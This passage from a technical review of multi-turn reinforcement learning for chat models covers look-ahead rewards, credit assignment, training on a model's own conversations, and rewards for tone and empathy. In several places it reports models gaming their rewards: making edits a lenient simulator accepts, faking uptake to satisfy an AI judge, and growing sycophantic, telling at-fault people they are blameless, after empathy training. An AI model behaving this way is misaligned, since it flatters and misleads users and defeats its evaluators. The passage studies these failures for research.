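2. Label each reply with the eventual outcome, reduced a little for every turn of delay.
3. Train a model to predict that label from the transcript and the reply. Its prediction is an estimate of the Q-value.
4. Run ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning on the recorded histories, with this prediction in place of the usual reward model.

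The method rests on a classical result called policy improvement. Suppose that in every state, the new policy $\pi'$ chooses replies with at least as high an average Q-value as the old policy $\pi$ does:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,y)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,y)\big] \quad \text{for all } s$$

Then whole conversations by $\pi'$ score at least as well on average as those by $\pi$. To see why, let the new model $\pi'$ write only the first reply and the old model $\pi$ write the rest. By assumption, the expected score doesn't fall. Now let the new model write the second reply as well, then the third, and so on. The expected score doesn't fall at any step, and at the end the new model writes every reply.

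Training one reply at a time is therefore fine if each reply's score accounts for the rest of the conversation. A developer could keep the existing optimiser and replace only the reward model. The guarantee assumes accurate predictions, even for replies the old model rarely gave. The new model will also lead conversations into situations missing from the predictor's training data, so the developer has to collect new conversations and retrain the predictor. The teaching experiment collected its labels only once, without this step.

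A 2026 revision renames the method Iterative Policy Optimization (IterPO) and tests it on six negotiation games. Qwen2.5-7B plays both sides, but only one side learns. Training runs for four rounds of 400 conversations. A baseline uses the same optimiser but counts only the reward immediately after each reply.

| Negotiation | Before training | Immediate reward | Look-ahead reward |
|---|---|---|---|
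| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Counting the rest of the conversation in the reward helped most when the deal covered several issues, and added almost nothing in simple price haggling. In the job negotiations, the trained model learned to concede on less valuable issues in exchange for gains on more valuable ones. Averaged over the six games, the immediate reward alone produced about three fifths of the improvement.

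The look-ahead reward also made conversations shorter. Each turn of delay cut the reward by 10%, so a deal in a ten-turn conversation was worth 39% of its full value. In four of the games, the main change was that the model reached an acceptable proposal sooner, after asking what the other side wanted. The deals also improved, so the model wasn't merely rushing. This discount suits a sale, but it would penalise a conversation with a grieving person for every additional turn.

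### Sharing one score among many replies

When a ten-turn conversation gets a single score, the simplest approach is to give that score to all ten replies. If the conversation ends well, any replies that made things worse are rewarded too. Over many conversations this partly averages out, because good replies appear more often in successful ones, but the longer the conversations are, the harder it is to tell which replies mattered. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this "credit assignment" problem, gives the example of one wrong command at turn 3, after which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

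An accurate Q-value would solve the problem, because the advantage computed from it is exactly the credit a reply should get. Wu and colleagues estimate the Q-value through extra simulation, while Lang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues train a model to predict it. Wang and colleagues compared alternatives that need less computation on two of CollabLLM's tasks and on simulated medical consultations.

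Their own method trains a copy of the chat model to predict the final score. The prediction comes from how the copy's word probabilities differ from those of a frozen version, so it can be split into a separate amount $c_k$ for each reply. A formula then turns these amounts into shares of the final score $R$:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{c_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\eta}}, \qquad r_k = w_k R$$

For three replies with amounts of 2, 1 and 0, $\eta = 1$ gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. A very small $\eta$ gives nearly all of the score to the first reply, and a very large one splits it evenly.

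The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model with one of the three training algorithms they tried.

| How replies share the final score | Mathematics | Documents | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Every reply gets the full score | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares, equal on average | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| A language model sets the shares | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
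| Learned shares | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

For diagnosis, nearly all the improvement came simply from rewarding whole conversations. Sharing the reward better mattered more for documents, and it contributed about half the gain for mathematics. The advantage over a language-model judge isn't always this clear, and with another algorithm it almost disappeared for documents.

Three experts also picked the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations. The learned shares matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance and 58 for Gemini 3 Pro. But the shares can't be negative, so a harmful reply in a successful conversation still receives a small reward. Training compares each conversation with others that start from the same request, which can only partly correct this.

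Other recent methods assign credit differently. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats a whole reply, rather than each token, as one action when it estimates the advantage. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit to turns without a separate value network or extra simulated continuations. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a user simulator, then uses the simulated user's thoughts and reactions to write coaching notes on individual replies. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the user's next reaction as credit for what the agent has just said. This takes little extra work because the reaction is already in the transcript, but it accounts for only the next message and could reward a reply that merely pleases the user.

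Rewarding success on a whole task can also leave the individual steps no better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied models that write code or play a grid game over many turns, and found that training mainly taught them to recover from mistakes. The researchers compared a model's next step before and after training, starting from the same situations. The trained version took the better step in only 47% of coding situations and 43% of game situations. Those figures rose to 67% and 66% after the researchers inserted a mistake.

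This makes the trained model weaker when it has few turns. Training raised the share of coding tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts from 48.3% to 59.0% with the full number of turns, but lowered it from 34.0% to 29.2% with a quarter of them. Varying the turn limit during training fixed this, raising the share to 61.2% with all the turns and 38.1% with a quarter.

Some of the apparent decline in single steps may be harmless. Zhu and colleagues scored each coding step by the tests it passed, which undervalues an exploratory attempt just as next-turn rewards undervalue a question. That can't explain the decline in the game, where they calculated each move's value assuming perfect play afterwards. These are not chat tasks, but people can leave a chat at any point, so a chat model trained only on long conversations might develop the same weakness.

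### Why none of the rewards covered presence or tone

| Method | What the reward measures | Who plays the user in training | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues) | task success, length, interactivity | GPT-4o-mini | several continuations for each scored reply | three simulated tasks, 201 people |
| MTPO (Lang and colleagues) | which whole conversation is better | a small fine-tuned model | pairs of full conversations and a value network | simulated lessons and car sales |
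| Iterative PPO (Jiang and colleagues) | the outcome, discounted for delay | Qwen2.5-7B in tests, real customers in the proposal | a new batch of conversations each round | six simulated negotiations |
| Learned shares (Wang and colleagues) | task success, length | Qwen2.5-14B | an extra model trained alongside | three simulated tasks, 32 conversations checked by experts |

Most of these rewards depend on an answer that a program can check, such as a solved problem, a target document or an agreed price. Keeping someone company through bad news has no reference solution, so $y_g$ in CollabLLM's formula would be empty.

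Under the instructions for scoring interactivity, an assistant earns top marks if it is engaging, asks all the relevant questions and clearly addresses the user's needs, so a model could score well even if it questioned a distressed person briskly. CollabLLM's published system prompt tells the assistant to adapt its tone to the user's emotional state, but no part of the reward measures whether it does.

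Lang and colleagues came closest, with a preference prompt that asks for a teacher who explains things enthusiastically and a student who feels comfortable asking questions. But the judge gives one overall verdict, and nobody measured manner separately, so we can't tell from the results whether the teacher became steadier in tone or more patient.

CollabLLM's two-turn window can also miss benefits that come later. In the earlier example of the person whose friend had stopped talking to them, the benefit of a patient reply appeared three messages later, when the person mentioned a quarrel. The simulation would normally have stopped by then, and the length penalty would have counted against the patient conversation.

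Mathematically, $R(\tau)$ can be any score that someone can give a conversation, so it could include the penalty for unexplained changes of tone discussed earlier. For emotional support, *EIBench* (2026) and *MICA* (2026) already combine turn-level credit with rewards for longer-term results. In *EIBench*, a turn earns credit when the simulated user becomes less upset or more willing to engage.

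## Learning to continue conversations the model has itself shaped

Rewards for whole conversations measure how good a model's reply was, but developers still have to choose which conversations the model practises on. In last-turn training, the model never practises continuing from its own habits and mistakes, so the conversations it trains on differ from the ones it later has with users. This mismatch is called covariate shift.

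### How a lapse at turn 3 reaches turn 4

Suppose someone is writing about their father's illness. In its first two replies, the model writes a few plain sentences and asks one question. At turn 3 the person mentions a hospital appointment, and the model replies with the heading "Next steps" and six bullet points.

Before turn 4, the chat template adds the checklist to the transcript with the same label as the first two replies. The model continues the text in front of it, and the assistant's latest reply in that text is a list, so another list becomes more likely. Someone who receives a checklist may also write back about parking and paperwork instead of their father, which makes a second checklist look suitable. If the model writes one, half of its replies are lists when turn 5 begins.

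A model trained on a skilled counsellor's dialogues may get no practice at dropping a manner it shouldn't have adopted, because every earlier reply in those dialogues is good. Dropping one seems to be hard. In Anthropic's takeover test, Claude Opus 4.5 rarely corrected course when it continued sycophantic conversations that an older model had started.

### How errors add up

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed the same problem in programs that learn a task by copying an expert, such as steering a car in a racing game. An expert driver stays on the road, so recordings of the expert contain few examples of getting back onto it. A learner that drifts off the road is therefore in an unfamiliar situation and is likely to make more mistakes.

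Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, measured on the expert's own histories. There are $H$ steps, and each costs at most 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon H^2$$

The square appears because the learner has $H$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $H$ steps.

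Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a second bound, for a learner whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ on the histories it produces itself:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon H$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $H = 20$ and $u = 1$, the first bound allows an extra cost of $0.01 \times 400 = 4$ and the second only $0.01 \times 20 = 0.2$. For 20-turn conversations, the first bound therefore allows up to four extra bad replies per conversation, and the second up to one in every five conversations.

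The figure of 4 is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also describe a learner that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and the arithmetic of that example fits tone well. Suppose a model has two tones and keeps whichever it used last, except that it switches by mistake 1% of the time. After a switch, it stays in the wrong tone until another mistake switches it back, so it averages about 1.9 replies in the wrong tone out of 20. If each mistake affected only one reply, the average would be 0.2.

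The second bound is also harder to achieve, because a 1% error rate on the model's own conversations, which include its lapses, takes more skill than the same rate on an expert's. Some mistakes are also hard to recover from. If a flippant remark makes a grieving person leave, $u$ can be as large as the number of remaining turns, and the second bound loses its advantage over the first.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the examples collected so far. Then the cycle repeats. For a chat model, counsellors would write better replies at points in the model's own conversations, including just after a lapse. This would supply the missing examples of recovery but would take the counsellors' time in every round.

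### REFUEL

REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, uses a reward model instead of an expert:

1. The current model holds a conversation with a simulated user.
2. The training program returns to a random turn, and the model writes a second reply there.
3. The model and the simulated user continue from the second reply to the end.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
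5. The model trains on the difference between the scores, and the updated model starts again at step 1.

Let $s$ be the shared beginning, $y$ and $y'$ the two replies, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ the complete conversations. If $\pi_t$ is the current model, $\pi$ the new one and $\eta$ a number that controls how far training moves it, the loss for one pair is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right] - \big[r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big]\right)^2$$

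The first bracket measures how much more the probability of $y$ has risen than that of $y'$. The loss is zero when this matches the difference in reward. If the conversations score 0.7 and 0.4 and $\eta = 1$, the odds of $y$ over $y'$ should rise by a factor of $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$.

The final score also depends on luck, because the user and the model could have continued in many ways. The average of $r(\tau)$ over those continuations is the Q-value of $y$, and the average of $r(\tau')$ is the Q-value of $y'$ in the same situation, so the difference in scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values. A single pair can rank the two replies wrongly, but the errors average out over many pairs. If the two conversations began differently, the difference in scores would also reflect how well each had gone before the reply, and a good reply in a difficult conversation could score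 lower than a poor reply in an easy one. The shared beginning also cancels a term that depends only on $s$, which some other methods need a second network to estimate.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, with the larger Llama-3.1-70B as the simulated user. For 500 starting prompts, GPT-4 compared each trained version's dialogues with the original model's after each of five turns. Four of the versions share nearly the same loss, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the histories from that of the reward. The table shows each version's win rate against the original model, in percent.

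| Who wrote the earlier replies in training | What the model trained on | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models or people | last reply only | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| The current model | last reply only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| Other models or people | any reply, scored at the end | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| The current model (REFUEL) | any reply, scored at the end | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |

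Ordinary last-turn training did best at turn 1, but by turn 4 it lost more often than it won. REFUEL did better in the later turns than in the first two. At turn 5, using the model's own histories raised the win rate by 9.4 points when only the last reply was trained and by 4.0 points when any reply could be trained. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points, so only the first difference is convincing.

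The versions also differed in the length of their training conversations. More than half of the recorded conversations had a single turn and only about 3% had five, whereas the simulated ones were spread evenly from one to five turns. The versions that used their own histories therefore trained on far more long conversations, which could explain part of their lead in the later turns.

A second experiment makes length a less likely explanation. The user's questions came, in order, from existing dialogues, and REFUEL still beat last-turn training by 3 points on one dataset and 9 on another.

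### Own conversations are not always enough

Later methods also train on the model's own conversations, but the results depend heavily on who plays the user. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared training on fixed conversation histories with training on live conversations for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who divided one score among many replies.) The model tutored a simulated student in mathematics in one task and edited a document with a user in the other.

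| Training | Mathematics, % correct | Similarity to the target document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Own conversations, ordinary simulator | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Own conversations, trained simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 |

Live practice helped in mathematics but made document editing much worse. Wang and colleagues blame simulated users that accept bad edits, so that the model learns to make edits the simulator will accept instead of improving the document. Training the simulator beforehand fixed this. They describe the trained simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but its training conversations came from Qwen3-235B, a larger model that also played the user. They also prove that a simulator's errors can accumulate quadratically over a conversation, just as the model's own can.

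Training a model on its own conversations also helps little unless the training signal identifies what to change. In the negotiation games of Jiang and colleagues, one baseline trained the model to imitate its own messages from negotiations that had ended in agreement. Its average score over the six games rose from about 0.47 to 0.48, compared with about 0.62 for the look-ahead reward.

Generating new conversations at every update takes a lot of compute. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead collects conversations from a fixed reference model and fine-tunes on them, giving more weight to those that earned higher rewards. The paper reports results at least as good as multi-turn reinforcement learning. As the trained model moves away from the reference, though, the collected histories will be less like the ones it would produce, which could bring back some of the original mismatch.

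### Holding on to earlier reasoning

The sharded tests by Laban and colleagues suggested that models rely too much on their earlier answers. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this tendency, which they call contextual inertia, in two kinds of conversation. In one, the user gives the facts piece by piece. In the other, the user states the whole problem with some wrong figures and then corrects them. Waiting before answering helps with the first kind but not the second, where the model has no reason to expect a correction.

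GPT-4o rated how closely the reasoning in each final reply followed the reply before it. Some similarity is natural because both replies address the same problem, but it was usually high, and about equally high whether the conversation led to a right or a wrong answer. The models tended to reuse their earlier reasoning whether or not it was sound.

Chen and colleagues then examined failures on problems that the model usually solved when it had all the facts at once. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of these failures to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading. That is one AI judge's opinion, but repeated sampling also supports it. The models could still find the right answer when they received the facts in pieces, but they were less likely to do so. Accuracy fell by over 20% on average when the model had one attempt, but by less than 7% when one correct answer in eight attempts was enough.

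In one example, the user wants to know the total cost of John's physical therapy. He attended two-hour sessions twice a week for six weeks at $125 an hour, so the total is $3,000. Before the user gave the hourly price, a reply had included a made-up insurer that pays 80%. The untrained model deducted the insurer's share and answered $600. After training, the model had the same made-up insurer in its history but ignored it and answered $3,000.

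### Single-turn answers as anchors

The training relies on the fact that the model is usually better at these problems when it gets everything in one message. Chen and colleagues keep only the conversations where this is true, and train the final reply. A correct answer earns 1 point. The reply also earns an anchor reward, which measures how likely the original model would have been to write the same words if it had received all the user's facts at once:

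$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid i_{\text{full}}, m_{<t})\right)^{1/n}, \qquad R = R_v + \tfrac{1}{8} R_s$$

Here $m_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a reply of $n$ tokens, $i_{\text{full}}$ is the merged request, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $R_v$ is the point for correctness. A three-token reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gets an anchor reward of about 0.76. The merged request doesn't mention insurance, so a reply that deducts an insurer's share should score lower. In this way, the model's single-turn ability helps correct its multi-turn behaviour.

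The training used only 500 to 600 conversations per model, all about mathematics. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved, with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, as a comparison.

| Model | Facts added: before | Facts added: ordinary | Facts added: anchors | Facts corrected: before | Facts corrected: ordinary | Facts corrected: anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
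| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

The total gains are large, but ordinary reinforcement learning produced at least half of the improvement in every row. The anchors added another 4 to 8 points when the user supplied new facts, but almost nothing when the user corrected earlier ones. They seem to have helped the skill carry over to programming, where all four models improved. Single-turn scores in mathematics barely changed.

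The anchor reward also worked nearly as well without the point for correctness, so developers might be able to use it where no program can check the answer.

Training a model to decline to answer produces similar gains when facts arrive gradually. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), the model holds its own conversations during training. Some end before the user has supplied enough information, and in those the model earns its reward by declining to answer. On four tasks, Qwen2.5-7B kept an average of 76% of its single-turn performance with this method and 74% with anchors.

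Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the case for training a model on conversations it wrote itself. Their method is a form of last-turn training, and Qwen2.5-3B wrote the conversations for all the models in the table. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 57.2 when trained on its own conversations and 55.3 when trained on those by Llama-3.2-3B. Llama scored 49.8 with one source and 50.0 with the other. Apparently, it mattered more that the histories contained flaws than that the model had written them. The two models are similar in size and may make similar mistakes, so the source could still matter when the model writing the conversations differs more from the one being trained. But if the result holds, developers could prepare a model for its own lapses by planting lapses in recorded dialogues.

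### How much the earlier replies matter

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the harm from earlier replies as an inequality. If $U$ is everything the user has written and $A$ the model's earlier replies, then on average

$$p(\text{correct} \mid U, A) < p(\text{correct} \mid U)$$

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured this effect on the six sharded tasks. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. The five models they tested included newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

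Removing the earlier replies raised the average score by only 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 2,973 conversations. About a third of the tasks had gone clearly worse when given in pieces than when given in full, so the removal recovered only a small part of the loss. It also discarded any useful work the replies contained.

Li and colleagues then took 237 of the conversations that had gone worse and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Because each conversation had about six attempts, some of these improvements may be luck, but in a check on one model, replacing a reply helped more than generating the later replies again.

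These results suggest that a few bad replies cause much of the harm, and that earlier replies explain less of the overall loss than the 70% to 90% figure implies. But the two studies measured different things, since Chen and colleagues examined only failures on problems the model could usually solve.

Reasoning before each reply may protect a model from some of this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that in long, simple tasks, a model's past errors lead to more errors, and that hiding older turns helps. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), those experiments found the effect in models of every size tested, but not when the models reasoned first. Yet Chen and colleagues traced over 70% of o3's failures to its earlier replies, even though o3 reasons first. Reasoning may be better at catching an error in a running total than at questioning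 an assumption the conversation is built on.

### From wrong answers to the wrong tone

Most of these experiments count correct answers. The closest evidence on manner comes from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations. It found that models carry over quirks of style as well as errors from their earlier replies, and often rehash what they have already written. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary shortened the typical new reply by about a quarter and often maintained or improved its quality. But the researchers scored quality and relevance, not tone.

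Deleting or summarising old replies is also a doubtful remedy for drift in tone. To keep a steady register, a model has to match how it has been speaking, and it can't match replies it no longer sees. Arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because the best final answer depends only on the facts.

Anchors have a similar weakness because they favour what the model would have written if it had received the whole story in one message. For a grieving person at turn 6, that could be a complete set of suggestions, which would reflect the completion bias that training should remove. After anchor training, models still followed their earlier reasoning when it was good and followed it less when it was bad. A steady tone requires this kind of selectivity, but Chen and colleagues showed it only for mathematics.

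REFUEL is easier to adapt because its reward can be any score for a whole conversation. Gao and colleagues used a general reward model and had GPT-4 judge which dialogue was better overall. In their published examples, REFUEL's replies built on earlier turns, while the other versions tended to start over. A steadier manner might be part of the improvement in later turns, but nobody measured tone or presence separately.

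*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) plants a wrong answer in an earlier assistant message and then asks the model for the solution. A direct test of tone could use a similar design, replacing the third reply in a supportive conversation with a brisk checklist and counting how many turns a model needs to return to its earlier tone. Researchers could compare models trained on clean dialogues, on dialogues with planted lapses, and on their own conversations. If the first group recovered more slowly than the second, that would suggest that training on flawed histories helps with tone as well as arithmetic. If the third group recovered faster still, that would suggest that it also matters whether the model wrote the histories itself.

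## Rewarding presence and a steady register directly

A test with planted lapses could show whether a model recovers its tone. To train a model to recover, developers also need a score for tone and presence that a program can calculate over thousands of conversations. CollabLLM and similar methods don't have one. A few recent projects have built parts of such a score, but models exploited several of those parts.

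### What a reward could measure

For register, a classifier could rate each reply's formality $f_k$ and warmth $w_k$ from 0 to 1. The simplest penalty is the distance between the ratings of one reply and the next, but this would teach the model to continue a lapse in tone rather than correct it. The penalty counts two jumps if the model slips into a brisk checklist and then returns to its earlier tone, but only one if it keeps writing checklists.

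It is better to compare each reply with a target $(f_k^*, w_k^*)$. The target starts at a register that suits the opening message and moves only when the user's messages give a reason:

$$D = \sum_k \big(|f_k - f_k^*| + |w_k - w_k^*|\big)$$

Now a lapse costs something for as long as it lasts, and returning costs nothing.

Presence needs several measures. Let $U$ be the share of relevant earlier details that the model takes up. Let $M$ be the number of mistimed replies, which includes both advice that comes too early (as in the dementia study's counts) and advice that the model withholds after the person asks for it. Finally, let $E$ be the change in a simulated user's feeling, from −1 to 1. A possible reward is

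$$R = U - M - D + \tfrac{1}{4}E$$

Feeling has a small weight because flattery can also improve it.

The scores in this example are invented. Someone jokes about packing for a house move, then about the van their brother is lending them. At turn 3 they mention that they're moving because their mother has died, and at turn 4 that they can't face leaving her garden. At turn 5 they ask how to decide what to keep. At turn 6 they say they'll ring their brother, and wish the model good night.

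The target is (0.2, 0.5) for the first two turns and (0.3, 0.9) after that. One assistant listens at turns 3 and 4, then at turn 5 suggests taking a cutting from the garden and sorting the rest with the brother. Another responds to the news of the death with a checklist of legal tasks, rated (0.8, 0.4), and then recovers. A third, evasive assistant stays warm throughout but answers the question at turn 5 with another question.

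| Assistant | $U$ | $M$ | $D$ | $E$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| Checklist at turn 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.2 | −1.45 |
| Evasive | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

If the second assistant had kept its checklist tone to the end, $D$ would have been 4.0.

The ranking looks sensible, but a judge still has to set the target and decide which earlier details are relevant. $U$ is also easy to fake, since a model could score well on uptake by mentioning the garden in every reply. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained against an AI judge learned to reaffirm details of the conversation unnecessarily, ask superfluous questions and repeat recent messages word for word.

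### Training a model to stay in character

In 2023, Meta used a method called Ghost Attention to help Llama 2 keep a consistent manner throughout a conversation. Early versions of the model tended to stop following an opening instruction, such as to speak as a public figure, after a few turns. Meta's researchers attached the instruction to every user message, had the model write its replies, and then deleted the instruction from all but the first message. They fine-tuned the model on these dialogues, and in Meta's tests it still followed the instruction after 20 turns.

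The researchers trained only the final reply in each dialogue. Their method also needs an explicit instruction to repeat, and it gives the model no practice at changing its tone for a good reason.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used consistency as the reward in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the simulated user rather than the assistant, because language models often play people badly. For example, a simulated patient with depression may cheer up after one kind reply. The same method could also train an assistant.

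An AI judge $J$ returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit the persona description. Line-to-line consistency compares each reply $r_t$ with every earlier one, so a single contradiction is enough for a zero:

$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

A third measure uses questions about the persona, and checks whether the answers that the conversation implies still match the description.

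The measures can give very different scores. In open-ended conversation, an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.99 on line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency. It rarely contradicted itself but was often out of character. A reward based only on comparing replies with one another would not detect that the model was out of character.

Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. Consistency rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients, and it stayed high in longer dialogues. Fine-tuning on examples produced smaller gains.

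The paper gives two different sets of figures for how well the judge matches human opinion, so the true level of agreement is unclear. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its tables report an average of 0.55 between the judge and people and 0.30 among people, while its text reports 0.40 and 0.06. Both sets show that people often disagreed about what counts as consistent.

The unchanging persona is a bigger problem. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified shifts in tone. It could also penalise a patient who slowly feels better because the therapist listens well, and a patient who can't improve is of little use for training a therapist.

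Character training aims to shape the assistant's own manner. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models on 11 personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one, using written principles and synthetic text in which the model reflects on its character. They then analysed how training had changed which traits the models preferred to express. This shows which character a model has acquired, but testing whether that character holds steady would require tracking the same trait from turn to turn.

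The reward for the voice model in *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* was closer to this, combining general preferences with rubrics for coherence across turns and faithfulness to what the user had said earlier. The developers published no separate measure of persona drift, so the rubrics' effect on steadiness is unknown.

### Varying the support without changing the tone

A model can keep a steady tone and still respond to everything in the same way. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of supportive replies into ten tactics, such as validating, questioning and advising. They measured "stickiness", the probability that a tactic in one reply appears again in the next. It was 0.27 for human supporters and 0.50 to 0.56 for three older models. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their replies and asked questions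 in 25% to 34%, while people asked questions in 42% of theirs.

Their training method, MINT, adds a reward for variety to a reward for empathy. If $Q_t$ is the mix of tactics in the current reply and $P_{t-1}$ the mix in the one before, the novelty score is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_t(k) \ln \frac{Q_t(k)}{P_{t-1}(k)}$$

with a cap of 5. An identical mix scores 0. With the method's smoothing, two sentences of questions after two sentences of validation score about 2.0.

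The best version raised empathy ratings by 25.3% on average in two small models and reduced stickiness by 26.3% in the larger one. An AI judge gave the empathy ratings, though it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

The novelty score compares each reply only with the one before it, so a model that alternates between two mixes gets the maximum score every time. The score could also push a model to give advice at turn 4 just because it listened at turn 3, even when the person needed two turns of listening. Tying variety to empathy should limit this, but the novelty score doesn't account for whether the person's latest message called for a change.

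### Rewarding the user's feelings

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated user's mood as the whole reward. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the user feels and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100.

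The trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of such conversations. The share that ended in failure fell from 76% to 9%, and mathematics scores hardly changed. However, the training and the benchmark used the same kind of simulator, and DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both.

The training seems to have changed when the model gave advice. Advice remained rare throughout, but it lowered the user's mood at first and improved it by the end of the best run, as one would expect if the model had learned to wait for a suitable moment. Expressions of deep empathy became more than eight times as common, but praise also increased, which is less reassuring.

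In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied clarifying questions) found a serious side effect. In the original training, 24.6% of the simulated users secretly hoped that the model would clear them of blame. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the same model with the share of such users ranging from 0% to 50%. They then showed each version 1,000 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. They used the forum's verdicts as the correct answers, and the forum had judged half the posters to be at fault.

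Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users made the model 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to tell an at-fault poster that they weren't in the wrong. Without such users, the rate stayed at its starting level.

The model hadn't become worse at telling the two groups apart. Signal-detection theory separates that ability, $d'$, from the readiness to say yes, $c$. If $H$ is the share of blameless posters whom the model clears, $F$ the share of at-fault posters whom it clears, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

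$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The untrained model had $H = 0.61$ and $F = 0.34$, so $d'$ was about 0.69 and $c$ about 0.07. A 50-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users lowered $c$ by 0.46. With $d'$ unchanged, that would raise $H$ to about 0.77 and $F$ to about 0.52, so the model would clear more people in both groups while distinguishing between them as well as before.

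The increase was nearly as large, 11 points instead of 13, when at-fault posters asked to be told directly if they were wrong. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the change. It also appeared in five of six usable models that other teams had released after similar empathy training, though these models differ from their starting points in several ways.

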